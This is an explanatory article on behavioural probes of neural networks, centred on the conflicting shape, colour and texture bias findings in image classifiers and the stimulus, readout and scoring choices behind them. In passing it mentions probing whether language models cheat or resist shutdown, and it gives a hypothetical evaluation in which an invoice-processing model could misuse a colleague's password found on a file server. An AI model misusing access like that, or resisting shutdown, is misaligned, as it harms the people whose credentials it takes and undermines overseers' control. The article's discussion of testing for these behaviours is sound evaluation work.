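# Why behavioural probes of neural networks give conflicting answers across stimulus sets

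## What a behavioural probe of a neural network is

A behavioural probe is a test that infers a property of a model from its responses to inputs designed for the purpose. Here the models are neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. What a network has learned is stored in millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can simply read its behaviour from them. Researchers have therefore borrowed methods from psychologists, who face a similar difficulty with the human mind. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued for this approach and set out a procedure for it in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*. Psychologists had long run behavioural probes on neural networks that served as models of human thinking, but the newer aim was to understand networks that engineers build for practical work.

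Researchers have since used probes to ask whether image-recognition networks identify objects by shape or by texture, how well language models reason, what political opinions they express, and whether they will cheat or resist being switched off. Two sets of pictures or questions meant to measure the same trait often give conflicting answers, with one suggesting that a network has the trait and the other that it doesn't. This is largely because of how researchers construct the tests, and a word-learning game for small children illustrates that construction.

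### The word-learning test of 1988

In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones published *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning*, a study of how two- and three-year-olds extend a new word to other objects. The experimenter put a small U-shaped wooden object in front of the child and said "This is a dax." The child then saw other objects. Some were the same shape but larger, some were the same size but made of sponge or cloth-covered wood, and some matched the first in size and material but had a different shape. According to Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog*, the experimenter either held up one toy and asked "is this a dax?" or held up two and asked which of them was a dax.

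Both the word and the object were new to the child. Van der Zee, Zulch and Mills (2012) explain in *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)* that the child could otherwise have answered from earlier experience with either. Children and adults mostly gave the name to objects of the same shape as the one first named, a tendency psychologists call the shape bias. The bias is specific to naming, and disappears when the experimenter shows the same kind of objects without a noun, according to Lagarrigue and Thibaut (2025) in *Relation between dimensional distinctiveness and comparison format*.

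Later versions of the task added colour to the properties that varied among the 1988 objects. In one of these, described in *Known and Novel Noun Extensions*, Yoshida and Smith showed three-year-olds a green clay object, then one object that matched it in material, one in colour and one in shape. Kenderla, Kim and Kibbe (2023), in *Competition Between Object Topology and Surface Features*, give a typical script for a trial. The experimenter says "Look, this is a toma!", lays out a shape match, a texture match and a colour match, and asks the child to point to the one that is also a toma. A cue is any kind of information in the input that could guide the response, so shape, texture, colour and size are all cues here.

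The original experiment was small, with a sample of 12 according to Kenderla and colleagues. Kucker, Samuelson, Smith and colleagues review thirty years of this research in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*. They concede that the early sample sizes and statistical power would not satisfy a reader today, but they consider the effect robust because so many later studies found it.

### Classifiers, embeddings and prompts

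A deep neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) describes the network's behaviour as the joint product of the units, the strengths of the connections (the weights) and their arrangement (the architecture). Training gradually adjusts the weights so that the network makes fewer errors on a set of examples.

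An image classifier is a network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each category on a fixed list. The usual list comes from ImageNet, a photo collection whose standard version has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. In 2012 a network named AlexNet classified 50,000 new ImageNet photographs with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's best program. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the top five guesses. By the time Wichmann and Geirhos wrote, the best networks had an error rate below 1% on this measure. Such a classifier has no label for a dax and cannot output "none of these".

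Two architectures recur in the vision studies. The first layers of a convolutional neural network (CNN) respond to small local patches of the picture, picking up things like edges a few pixels wide, and later layers combine those responses over larger areas. ResNet-50 is the standard example. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on. The difference matters for a dispute about shape because an outline stretches across the whole picture, while a texture is visible in any small piece of it.

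Just before a classifier settles on its probabilities, it holds a summary of the picture as a list of numbers, 2,048 of them in ResNet-50. Such a list is an embedding. Pictures that the network treats as alike tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how similar the directions are. For two embeddings a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a · b multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and |a| is the length of a. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Take embeddings of only two numbers. If a reference picture has the embedding (3, 1), a picture at (2, 1) has a cosine similarity of about 0.99 to it, and a picture at (1, 3) has one of 0.6.

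With this tool, the children's game can be adapted to a network almost directly. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) use a triplet test. They feed three pictures through a network one at a time: an anchor that stands in for the dax, a second picture that shares only the anchor's shape, and a third that shares only its texture. They then compute the cosine similarity between the anchor's embedding and each of the other two. If the shape match is closer to the anchor, the trial counts as a shape decision; otherwise it counts as a texture decision. The children's preference depends on the noun, but the calculation doesn't include it, so the network version measures only the similarity between pictures.

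A cue conflict test uses the classifier's own labels instead of comparing embeddings. The experimenter makes a picture with, say, the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and records whether the network labels it "cat" or "elephant". Ritter and colleagues compared embeddings in 2017, and Robert Geirhos and colleagues used labels in 2019. The original disagreement over shape, colour and texture arose from those two studies.

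Language models need a different set-up. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. The experimenter supplies a prompt, which may contain instructions, a role to play, background documents and a question. To produce an answer, the software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the highest-scoring token. If the only two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the first is drawn 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can yield different answers, so experimenters usually run it many times and report how often each answer occurs. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they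 answer, and some can operate other software, so the response may be an action such as opening a file.

### Five choices behind every result

Building a probe requires choosing a stimulus set (images, texts or scenarios), a question, a readout, a score and a model. The readout is the rule that turns the model's output or internal features into a recorded answer.

| Choice | Child | Image network | Language model |
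|---|---|---|---|
| Stimuli | Objects on the table | Pictures | Scenarios or test items |
| Question | "Is this a dax?" or "Which of these is a dax?" | Which label fits, or which picture lies closer to the anchor | The wording and the answers on offer |
| Readout | A nod or a pointing finger | The most probable label, or the higher similarity | The sampled text, or the probability of each answer |
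| Score | Share of choices that follow shape | Share of counted decisions that follow shape | Share of runs that show the behaviour |
| Model | Age, language, vocabulary | Architecture and training | Version and training |

Developmental studies include examples of most of these choices changing the answer. Lagarrigue and Thibaut showed this for the choice of stimuli by testing 300 preschoolers with unfamiliar objects that varied in shape and surface texture. Some children saw one object with its new name. Others saw two objects that shared the name and the texture but had different shapes, and these children chose the texture match more often, especially when the textures were easy to tell apart. Experimenters must also decide what counts as shape. Kenderla and colleagues cut figures out of cardboard, some with a hole in them, and asked whether children extend a name to the figure with the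 same outline or to the one that also has a hole. The two properties competed, which an experimenter who counts both as shape will miss.

How the question is asked matters as much. Kucker and colleagues report that when children of the same age and vocabulary are shown soft, deformable things, they accept matches in either shape or material if asked yes-or-no questions, but favour shape if they have to pick one. Warm-up rounds also shift the result. A child who has just matched a rubber duck to another duck then attends to shape, while one who has just matched balls of Play-Doh leans towards material. In one of the studies they review, 16-month-olds in a highchair, where they normally eat foods like porridge and apple sauce, chose by material more often than children at an ordinary table. A language model's prompt also contains context that an experimenter may not count as part of the question,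 such as the instructions and examples before the test item.

A readout can hide the difference between a preference and guessing. Given two objects, a child who guesses and a child drawn to both cues will each pick the shape match about half the time. Kenderla and colleagues added a third object that matched on neither cue. Children who are guessing should pick it in about a third of trials, while those drawn to both cues should hardly ever pick it. The triplet test has no such control. It records only which of two similarities is higher, so 0.9 against 0.2 counts the same as 0.412 against 0.411. Some details of the readout make little difference. Ritter and colleagues, and later Tartaglini and colleagues, replaced cosine similarity with other measures of distance and got much the same results.

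For the score, the vision studies mostly use a single number, also called shape bias, which is the share of counted decisions that follow shape and not the competing cue:

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + decisions for the other cue).

In a cue conflict test, a network may label the cat with elephant skin "bicycle". The usual formula for shape bias excludes answers like this, which match neither the shape nor the texture. If 100 pictures produce 30 shape answers, 20 texture answers and 50 that are neither, the formula gives a shape bias of 60%, although only 30% of all the answers follow shape. The triplet test excludes no answers, so percentages from the two tests do not mean the same thing.

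The last choice is whom or what to test. Van der Zee and colleagues ran the dax game with Gable, a border collie who could fetch 43 toys by name. After ten minutes with the new object and its name, Gable extended the word by size, choosing the dax-sized object over a larger one in all ten trials. After 39 days with the same object, he extended it by texture. One dog is weak evidence about dogs in general. The comparison with children is also looser than it looks, because the researchers had to change the stimuli to suit a dog. They replaced the sponge, which was a choking hazard, and made the size differences larger. Adapting a children's test for networks also forces researchers to change the stimuli.

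### Response, trait and prediction

An experimenter can make three different claims from one session with a child. The first is the observed response, that she pointed to the large U. The second is a trait the experimenter infers from a run of such responses, that she attends to shape when she learns the names of things. The third is a prediction, based on that trait, about situations outside the test, for instance that she will call a steel mug a cup after learning the word from a china one.

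Each step can fail separately. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the property it is said to measure. It is easy to read too much into a response. In the standard game, the shape match is an exact copy of a very simple form. According to *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias*, the game therefore requires a child to know that shape is the likely basis for a name and to attend to it, but not to break a complex object into parts and work out how they fit together. A child who is poor at that could still pass. The opposite error can occur when a test requires some ability besides the one it is meant to measure, which psychologists call a task demand. For example, a child who does not follow the question can fail for that reason alone.

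Showing that a probe result predicts behaviour elsewhere requires evidence from outside the test. For children, Kucker and colleagues cite experiments in which toddlers who were trained to acquire the shape bias early then learned nouns faster in daily life. Wichmann and Geirhos treat prediction and understanding as separate merits of a scientific model, and say a model may have one without the other. They also note that predicting new data is a stricter test of a model than fitting existing data.

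In Ritter and colleagues' procedure, the researcher proposes a property that a person can judge by eye, such as the shape of an object, predicts how a network that relies on that property should respond to various inputs, collects inputs that cover a good range of the property, and runs the experiment. They considered the method most valuable where training data are scarce and someone still needs to know how the network will behave.

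In safety work, developers nearly always have to decide on a release before the model has encountered the situations that worry them, and some of those situations are too dangerous to stage for real. Suppose a company wants a language model to process its invoices, with access to the office file server. Testers write 200 mock jobs in which a colleague's password lies in an open file and would speed up the work. The response is that the model leaves the password alone every time, and the trait inferred from it is "the model respects limits on its access". The company needs to predict whether the model will behave the same way next month, with real files, on jobs that nobody wrote in advance. If the real jobs were random draws from the same pool as the mock ones, 200 clean runs would put the rate of misuse below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. But real jobs may run longer or contain temptations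 that the testers did not think of, and the calculation gives no limit for those. Running 2,000 mock jobs from the same template without misuse would lower the figure to about 0.15%, but would still give no limit for jobs that differ in these ways.

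## The original disagreement over shape, colour and texture

In 2017, Ritter and colleagues reported that CNNs trained on ImageNet match objects by shape. In 2018, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues reported in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that such networks classify objects by texture. Both groups took the idea of a shape bias from the 1988 word-learning experiment, but Ritter's group tested shape against colour, while Geirhos's group tested it against texture.

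### Shape against colour

Ritter and colleagues worked with Inception, then one of the best ImageNet classifiers. Their copy had the right label among its top five predictions for 94% of photographs. They replaced its final step, which turns the embedding into label probabilities, with a nearest-neighbour rule. The rule stores a few labelled pictures and gives a new picture the label of the one with the closest embedding. This lets the network label objects outside its fixed list, much as a child does with a dax. With a single example of each category to choose from, the rule also classified new ImageNet photographs correctly 87.6% of the time.

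Each trial was a triplet test with colour in place of texture. The anchor, which the paper calls the probe, came with a shape match in a different colour and a colour match in a different shape. (One sentence in the paper swaps the definitions of the two matches, but the example pictures make the meaning clear.)

Linda Smith, one of the psychologists behind the 1988 study, supplied the first set of pictures. They showed ten triplets of objects from earlier experiments at her university, each photographed on five backgrounds, which made 50 triplets in all. One of the researchers assembled a second set of 30 triplets in about two days with Google Image Search, looking for objects unlikely to appear in ImageNet. All had white backgrounds.

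Inception's shape bias was 0.68 on the laboratory triplets (34 of 50) and 0.97 on the web triplets (29 of 30). A second model, which took Inception's embeddings as input and had extra training in learning categories from single examples, scored 0.70 and 1.00. Ritter and colleagues attributed the difference between the sets to greater variation in backgrounds in the laboratory pictures and in objects in the web pictures.

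Both figures need some caution. The laboratory set has only ten combinations of objects, so its 50 trials are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. If the backgrounds made no difference, there would be only ten, and a network that chose at random would get seven or more right about 17% of the time. In the web set, the shape match can be the same kind of object as the probe. In one triplet, the probe is a silver tuning fork, the shape match is a black tuning fork and the colour match is a silver guitar capo. ImageNet training pushes a network to give similar embeddings to objects of the same kind, and it could do so for the two forks using details other than their outline.

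The researchers also checked how much shape bias depended on the seed, the number that determines a network's random starting weights. Fifteen copies of Inception that differed only in their seeds ended training with an average shape bias of 0.628 on the laboratory set (standard deviation 0.049) and 0.958 on the web set (standard deviation 0.037). Two copies could easily score 0.58 and 0.68 on the same laboratory pictures. The copies had almost identical accuracy on ImageNet, and their accuracy had no detectable relation to their shape bias (the correlations were 0.15 and −0.06).

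Shape bias also changed during training. On the laboratory set, it began at an average of 0.448, a slight lean towards colour, and rose above 0.5 long before the networks had finished learning. It then kept fluctuating within a single network by up to three standard deviations. A measurement from one copy of a network may therefore differ from a measurement of another copy, or of the same copy a little later.

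Ritter and colleagues advised caution to anyone building a fruit classifier on these networks, because colour often matters more than shape in telling fruit apart. Their advice rests on a prediction about a task outside the probe, which they did not test.

### Photographic negatives

Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted a test that could run on thousands of pictures instead of a few dozen triplets, and chose photographic negatives. If a pixel has the value X in one colour channel, on a scale from 0 to 1, its value in the negative is

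X* = 1 − X,

so 0.9 becomes 0.1. The edges stay where they were, and people can usually still name the object. In earlier work with German traffic signs, human accuracy on negatives was only about 1% lower than on the originals. A network that goes by shape should cope about as well.

A small CNN trained on handwritten digits classified 99.5% of new digits correctly but only 28.3% of their negatives, which keep the shapes but invert the brightness. On colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell from 79.7% on the originals to 38.7% on the negatives. Guessing would have given 10%, so the networks could still use shape to some extent, though much less than people do.

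The researchers then trained the same architecture on digits in two other ways. One network saw negatives with their correct labels during training, and classified 99.5% of new negatives correctly. The other saw negatives with labels shifted by one, so that a negative 3 was labelled 4. This network could not rely on shape alone, because an ordinary 3 and a negative 3 have the same shape but different labels. It still classified 99.5% of ordinary digits correctly, but gave 0% of negatives their true labels. All three networks had the same accuracy on ordinary digits, so a user could not have predicted from that accuracy how each would classify negatives.

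Hosseini and colleagues concluded that CNNs have no shape bias by design, although they can learn one. Adding negative images of nine digits to the training set raised accuracy on negatives of the tenth from 28.3% to 97.7%, but only with batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside a network during training. Without it, accuracy on negatives of the tenth digit was 0%.

Ritter and colleagues attributed the bias partly to the ImageNet pictures and partly to the architecture. They had not claimed that it was built in, although the result is often cited as evidence against them. A low score on negatives is also hard to interpret. A negative alters nearly every pixel, so a network may fail on it because the whole picture is unfamiliar rather than because the network depends on the right colours.

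Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, swapped the colour channels, which turns a red strawberry blue but leaves its texture intact. This changes pictures less than making negatives does. On a standard measure of how far two collections of pictures differ, the swapped pictures from one dataset were 0.1 from the originals, and the negatives were 0.3 away. Across six datasets, networks did best on the original colours, worse in greyscale and worst with swapped colours. The size of the drop depended on the dataset. For example, networks trained from scratch lost far more in greyscale when identifying bird species than when identifying pet breeds. Networks pretrained on ImageNet relied less on colour. A network trained on ImageNet may therefore favour shape over colour, while one trained only to tell birds apart may not.

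### How the texture test worked

The usual account was that CNNs combine edges into parts and parts into whole objects. Geirhos and colleagues called this the shape hypothesis and listed Ritter's finding among the evidence for it. They also had reasons to doubt it, including results from BagNets, networks that use only small patches of a picture and cannot relate distant parts to each other. A BagNet with patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right ImageNet label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. If patches that small carry so much information, a network could do well on ImageNet without learning much about the shapes of whole objects. Geirhos and colleagues called the alternative, that texture matters more to CNNs than shape, the texture hypothesis.

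The researchers defined shape as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including contours inside the outline, whereas a silhouette is only the outline. They defined texture as an image region with "spatially stationary statistics", meaning roughly that any part of it looks like any other part. Elephant skin fits that definition. Bottles and clocks have no characteristic surface, so for manufactured objects the researchers used pictures of many copies side by side. A picture of many bottles therefore counts as bottle texture, even though each bottle has a shape. If a network recognises one of those bottles by its outline, the test still counts this as a texture decision.

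The researchers used 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 texture pictures, with ten photographs and three textures for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, chair and truck. They first removed cues one at a time. People and networks recognised almost all the original photographs, the greyscale versions and the textures. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the difference was even larger on line drawings of the edges.

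Geirhos and colleagues did not rely on those two results, although they seem to support the texture hypothesis. Silhouettes and edge drawings lack texture, but they also look nothing like the photographs the networks were trained on. CNNs generally handle such unfamiliar images badly, so the low scores could be due to either the missing texture or the unfamiliarity. The researchers needed images that looked more like photographs and contained both shape and texture cues.

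They made them by style transfer, a technique that Leon Gatys and colleagues had published in 2016. To put elephant skin on a cat, the software first runs the cat photograph through a CNN and records how a late layer responds. It then runs the elephant skin through the same network and records, for several layers, how strongly each pair of feature detectors responds together. If F_i(p) is the response of detector i at position p in the picture, the record for detectors i and j is

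G_ij = Σ_p F_i(p) F_j(p).

The sum runs over every position, so it preserves which features occur together and loses where they occur. That is why it captures a texture and ignores a layout. Finally, the software adjusts the pixels of a new picture, step by step, to make this total as small as possible:

L = α L_content + β L_style.

L_content is the distance between the new picture's late-layer responses and those of the cat, L_style is the distance between its G values and those of the elephant skin, and α and β set the balance between the two. The finished picture has the contours of a cat and the surface of an elephant, at least to a human eye. *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* (2023), a review of this research, warns that because the method uses a network's responses to generate the picture, it may add features that affect a network but are invisible to people, or destroy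 shape features that a network needs.

The test had five pictures for each of the 256 pairings of 16 shape categories with 16 texture categories, or 1,280 in total. The 80 pictures whose shape and texture came from the same category did not count towards the score.

Ten people took the main test. Each trial began with a small square for 300 milliseconds, followed by the picture for 200 milliseconds and a noise pattern for another 200. The participant then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 category icons. The noise pattern limits how long the visual system can process the picture, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process it in a single pass. Participants were told to click the category they saw and that there was no right or wrong answer. The whole study included nine experiments, 97 people and 48,560 trials.

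The networks classified the same pictures with their usual 1,000 ImageNet labels, which the researchers then grouped into the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

The score was the share of shape decisions among all shape and texture decisions, so answers that named any of the other 14 categories did not count. This affected a substantial fraction of the pictures, which both people and networks found hard to recognise. A participant who clicked icons at random would pick the shape category one time in 16 and the texture category equally often. Seven eighths of the answers would not count, and the shape bias would be 50%, higher than any of the four networks scored. A value near 50% can therefore mean either an even balance of the two cues or very little recognition of either. Geirhos and colleagues published the share of counted answers alongside their main results.

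| | Shape decisions | Texture decisions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

All four networks had a texture bias, though AlexNet's was mild. For example, ResNet-50 gave the cat with elephant skin a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant, 26.4% of being an indri (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% of being a black swan. That left about 0.1% for the other 997 labels, including every breed of cat. Networks that were much deeper, wider or more compact showed the same bias, as did one trained on Open Images, a different photo collection.

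### What the controls ruled out

Before making the conflict pictures, the researchers checked that all four networks recognised every object photograph and every texture picture, and replaced any picture that failed. A network that called a cat with elephant skin an elephant had therefore already recognised both the original cat and the original skin. The check showed that each network could recognise the textures alone, but not that it could recognise the shapes alone, because the object photographs also included texture, such as the cat's own fur. The silhouettes and edge drawings would have been the obvious test of shape alone, and the networks did poorly on them.

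A second control tested whether people's answers depended on the instructions. Ten more people saw the same pictures but were told to ignore the texture and click the shape, and their answers were almost the same as under the neutral instructions. Another ten were told to ignore the shape and click the texture, and they still showed a substantial shape bias. The human result therefore does not depend on the wording, and people found it very hard to respond to texture even when they tried.

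The preference for shape may be particular to people, though. Zaidi and Kar (2024), in *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, trained two macaques to choose between pairs of objects and then showed them the pictures from Geirhos and colleagues. Where shape and texture agreed, the monkeys were right 80% to 89% of the time. On elephant shapes with chair texture, their accuracy fell to 14%. Their performance varied with the pairing of shape and texture. Although the study tested only two animals, its results suggest that not every primate visual system has a steady preference for shape.

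For the third control, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures without style transfer, by filling an object's silhouette with a texture and leaving the background white. They showed 160 of these pictures to 32 people and to the networks. People again went by shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker than on the style-transfer pictures. The researchers thought the results were broadly in line with their main finding but harder to interpret, because a filled silhouette does not separate shape from texture as clearly. They reported them only in an appendix. The weaker bias also shows that the size of the texture bias depends on how the pictures are made, an issue that later critics of the test explored much further.

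### Training on paintings

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the cause was ImageNet. If texture is enough to classify most of its photographs correctly, a network is unlikely to learn anything harder. To test this, they re-rendered every photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a pool of 79,434, so a lemur might have the brushwork of a seascape. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, texture no longer indicated the label, but the contours mostly survived.

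Tests with BagNets confirmed that the repainting had removed local texture cues. The BagNet with 9-by-9 patches had the right label in its top five for 70.0% of ordinary photographs, but for only 10.0% of Stylized-ImageNet images, even after training on that dataset. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet reached 79.0% on it, and then scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs without further training. A ResNet-50 trained only on ordinary photographs scored 16.4% on the repainted ones.

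After retraining, ResNet-50's shape bias on the cue conflict test rose from 22% to 81%. The architecture was unchanged, so it could not have made the texture bias unavoidable. The retrained network was also more robust to most kinds of image distortion.

The retrained network also gave more shape answers than the ordinary one on filled silhouettes, which is evidence that it had not simply got used to stylised pictures. The researchers had partly anticipated this concern by using a different, faster method of style transfer for the training set than for the test, but the silhouettes are better evidence because they involve no style transfer.

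This agrees with what Hosseini and colleagues had found using negative images. In both studies, the researchers changed the training pictures so that one cue stopped predicting the label, and the network came to rely on another. Neither shape bias nor texture bias is a fixed trait of CNNs.

### Textures inside the outline

A few weeks after Geirhos's paper appeared, a group of psychologists published a similar test with more mixed results. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) took 40 silhouettes, half of animals and half of manufactured objects, and filled each with the surface of something else. A teapot had the dimples of a golf ball, and a camel had the stripes of a zebra. The texture stopped at the outline, as in Geirhos's filled silhouettes. The psychologists gave the pictures to VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16.

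For each picture, Baker and colleagues compared the probability of the shape's label with that of the texture's label. Texture was ahead in 23 pictures and shape in 17, giving a shape bias of 42.5%, well above the 17.2% that VGG-16 had scored with style transfer. Shape was ahead for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of the 20 animals, so a set of only tools and furniture would have suggested a shape bias, and a set of only animals a strong texture bias. Among the possible reasons they offered were that a sofa can have almost any covering while a leopard nearly always has spots, and that an animal's outline changes with its pose while a hammer's doesn't.

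The result also depended on the readout. The network's first choice was the shape's label in 5 pictures, the texture's label in 4, and neither in the other 31. For example, its top three labels for an airplane with otter fur were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook", in that order. Counting only the pictures where the first choice was the shape or the texture, as in the formula of Geirhos and colleagues, would give a shape bias of 56%, which is above half where the 42.5% was below it, though nine answers are too few to establish a preference.

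Baker and colleagues also showed the network the same 40 silhouettes in plain black. Its top five guesses included the right label for 20 of them, compared with 8 when the silhouettes had another object's texture. The network could therefore use some shape information that the conflicting texture had masked. The count also depended on colour, falling to 7 for white silhouettes on black and 9 for red ones on white. For example, the network recognised the black cannon, but its guesses for the red one included "fire engine".

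They then asked what kind of shape information this was. They cut six silhouettes into parts and rearranged them, which kept the local edges but destroyed the overall form. VGG-19 still had the right label in its top five for five of the six, while people who saw the pictures for one second named 23% of them. Next they gave the original six a jagged, saw-toothed edge, which ruined the local contours but kept the overall form. People named 92% of these, and the network got none. Six pictures make a small sample, but the difference between people and the network was large.

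The word "shape" is therefore ambiguous in all these studies. The network had access to local shape, such as the curve of a handle or the claw of a hammer, but apparently not to global shape, the way the parts fit together. Neither the triplets nor the style-transfer pictures separate the two, so a shape decision in either test could come from a few distinctive pieces of contour.

### Why both findings can be true

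Ritter and colleagues found that shape outweighed colour in their triplets, while Geirhos and colleagues found that texture outweighed shape in their conflict pictures. A network that gives most weight to texture, less to shape and least to colour would produce both results. For example, if matching texture added 3 points to a label's score, matching shape 2 and matching colour 1, shape would beat colour by 2 to 1 and texture would beat shape by 3 to 2. On an ordinary photograph of a cat, where all three cues agree, the label "cat" would get all 6 points, including 2 from shape, so the network would be using shape even though shape loses to texture in a conflict.

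Other results fit this ordering. Geirhos and colleagues found that removing colour from their photographs made almost no difference to the networks, as expected if colour had the least weight. GoogLeNet had a shape bias of 31.2% against texture, and Inception, a later version of the same network, favoured shape over colour in 68% of the laboratory triplets.

But researchers usually framed the disagreement as a single question about whether networks use shape. Geirhos and colleagues accurately described Ritter's result as shape mattering more than colour, but cited it as support for the hypothesis they were arguing against. Singh and colleagues listed it with studies showing that networks rely mainly on shape, and listed Geirhos's study as opposing evidence. Later work also simplified the result of Baker and colleagues. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*,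 by members of the same group, reports that when texture and shape conflicted, "the networks classified based on texture", although the original count was 23 to 17.

The two main studies differ in readout as well as in choice of cue. *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* traces much of the conflict to the readout. A network's embedding may contain shape information that a triplet test can detect but that has little influence on the label. Triplet results also depend on the layer tested. The review describes an experiment in which Guest and Love ran Ritter's triplets through Inception layer by layer. The probe was closer to the colour match in the lower layers and to the shape match in the higher ones.

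The ordering of texture, shape and colour is thus inferred from separate experiments with different networks, pictures and readouts, none of which measured all three pairings in one network with one method. In *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, Ge, Xiao and colleagues later measured the three cues side by side, using a system that computes shape, texture and colour features separately, joins them for the final decision and ranks their contributions. Their ranking may not apply to an ordinary CNN, which isn't designed to keep the cues separate.

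## The same pictures with the background texture removed

In the cue conflict pictures that Geirhos and colleagues made by style transfer, the texture fills the whole picture, so elephant skin covers the background as well as the cat. But in the children's game, only the object has the texture, and it sits on a plain table. Tartaglini and colleagues faded out the background of the style-transfer pictures step by step to see how much of the texture bias depended on the background texture.

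### Fading the background

Geirhos and colleagues had published a silhouette of every object. Tartaglini and colleagues used these as stencils and laid white over everything outside the object. The parameter α is the opacity of the white layer. On a scale where 1 is white, a background pixel with the value b becomes

b* = (1 − α) b + α.

The researchers used six values of α, from 0 (the original picture) to 1 (a plain white background) in steps of 0.2, and left the object unchanged. At α = 0.6, a dark background pixel with a value of 0.2 becomes 0.68, so the elephant skin around the cat is still visible but pale.

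The readout was the triplet test with cosine similarity. Each of the 1,200 conflict pictures served as the anchor for 28 randomly chosen triplets, for a total of 33,600 trials at each value of α. The researchers drew the triplets three times and averaged the results. Two pictures counted as a shape match only if their shape came from the same photograph, so two different cats did not qualify. The test therefore measures whether a network gives similar embeddings to the same outline with two different surfaces, not whether it treats cats in general as alike.

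| Model | Training | Shape bias at α = 0 | Shape bias at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet photographs with labels | 2% | Slightly above half |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | ImageNet photographs with labels | Strong texture bias | 70–80% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 400 million images with captions | Strong texture bias | 70–80% |
| SAYCam-S, a CNN | Video from a camera on one child's head, without labels | Strong texture bias | 70–80% |
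| DINO ResNet-50 | Photographs without labels | Slightly above half | Nearly 100% |
| Untrained ResNet-50 (average of ten) | None | Slightly above half | Well above half |

Shape bias rose in every model as the background faded. ResNet-50 favoured texture for most of the fade and ended with a shape bias of roughly 60%, judging by the range the paper gives for the same pictures in its second experiment. Tartaglini and colleagues concluded that the texture bias arises "in part" because the original pictures emphasise texture.

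They had no firm explanation for DINO's high score but suggested that it came from the blurred and recoloured photographs used in its training. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, had found that such changes raise shape bias, though blur or colour distortion alone added only about six percentage points in an ordinary ResNet-50.

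### Pictures or readout

Tartaglini and colleagues changed both the pictures and the readout, so either change could have produced the higher scores. At α = 0 the pictures are the originals, so any difference from the earlier result must come from the readout or from small differences between copies of the network. With these pictures, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22.1% when Geirhos and colleagues recorded its labels, but 2% in the triplet test. The new readout thus lowered ResNet-50's shape bias, so it cannot explain why that bias rose when the background faded.

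Hermann and colleagues found a similar gap on the original pictures. They classified each picture by the five others with the closest embeddings. With ResNet-50, this gave the picture's shape category 4.3% of the time and its texture category 60.5% of the time, a shape bias of about 7%, compared with 21.9% using the network's own labels. With AlexNet, shape bias was higher with neighbours (about 45%) than with labels (29.8%), although three quarters of the neighbour-based answers matched neither cue. An embedding readout therefore doesn't favour texture in every network. The choice of readout may matter even more for vision transformers than for ResNet-50. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports a shape bias of 45.4% for one version of ViT-B/16 using labels, whereas the ViT-B/16 in the triplet test had a strong texture bias.

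To check the effect of the pictures separately, Tartaglini and colleagues repeated the fading experiment with the original classification procedure, but only on the supervised models, because the procedure needs models that output labels. They report "a very similar pattern of results" in a footnote, without figures. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. It tested 86 networks with the background masked in the same way, and found that shape bias, adjusted for how accurately each network recognises shapes, rose substantially across the whole range of networks. The effect of the background is therefore well supported under more than one readout, but the level of shape bias is much less certain, since the same network can score 2% or 22% on the same pictures depending on the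 readout.

### Size, position and unfamiliar shapes

At α = 1, the anchor and its shape match have the same outline in the same place, so a network could treat them as similar simply because their white pixels coincide. In a second experiment, Tartaglini and colleagues shrank the white-background pictures to as little as 20% of their original size. They centred all the objects in one condition and placed each object at a random position in the other.

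When the objects were centred, every model had a shape bias of 90% to 100% at the smallest size and 60% to 100% at full size. ResNet-50's shape bias fell the most. The researchers suggested that a larger object shows a bigger and more detailed patch of texture. Shrinking a picture also removes fine surface detail, so the high scores at small sizes may be partly due to a weaker texture cue.

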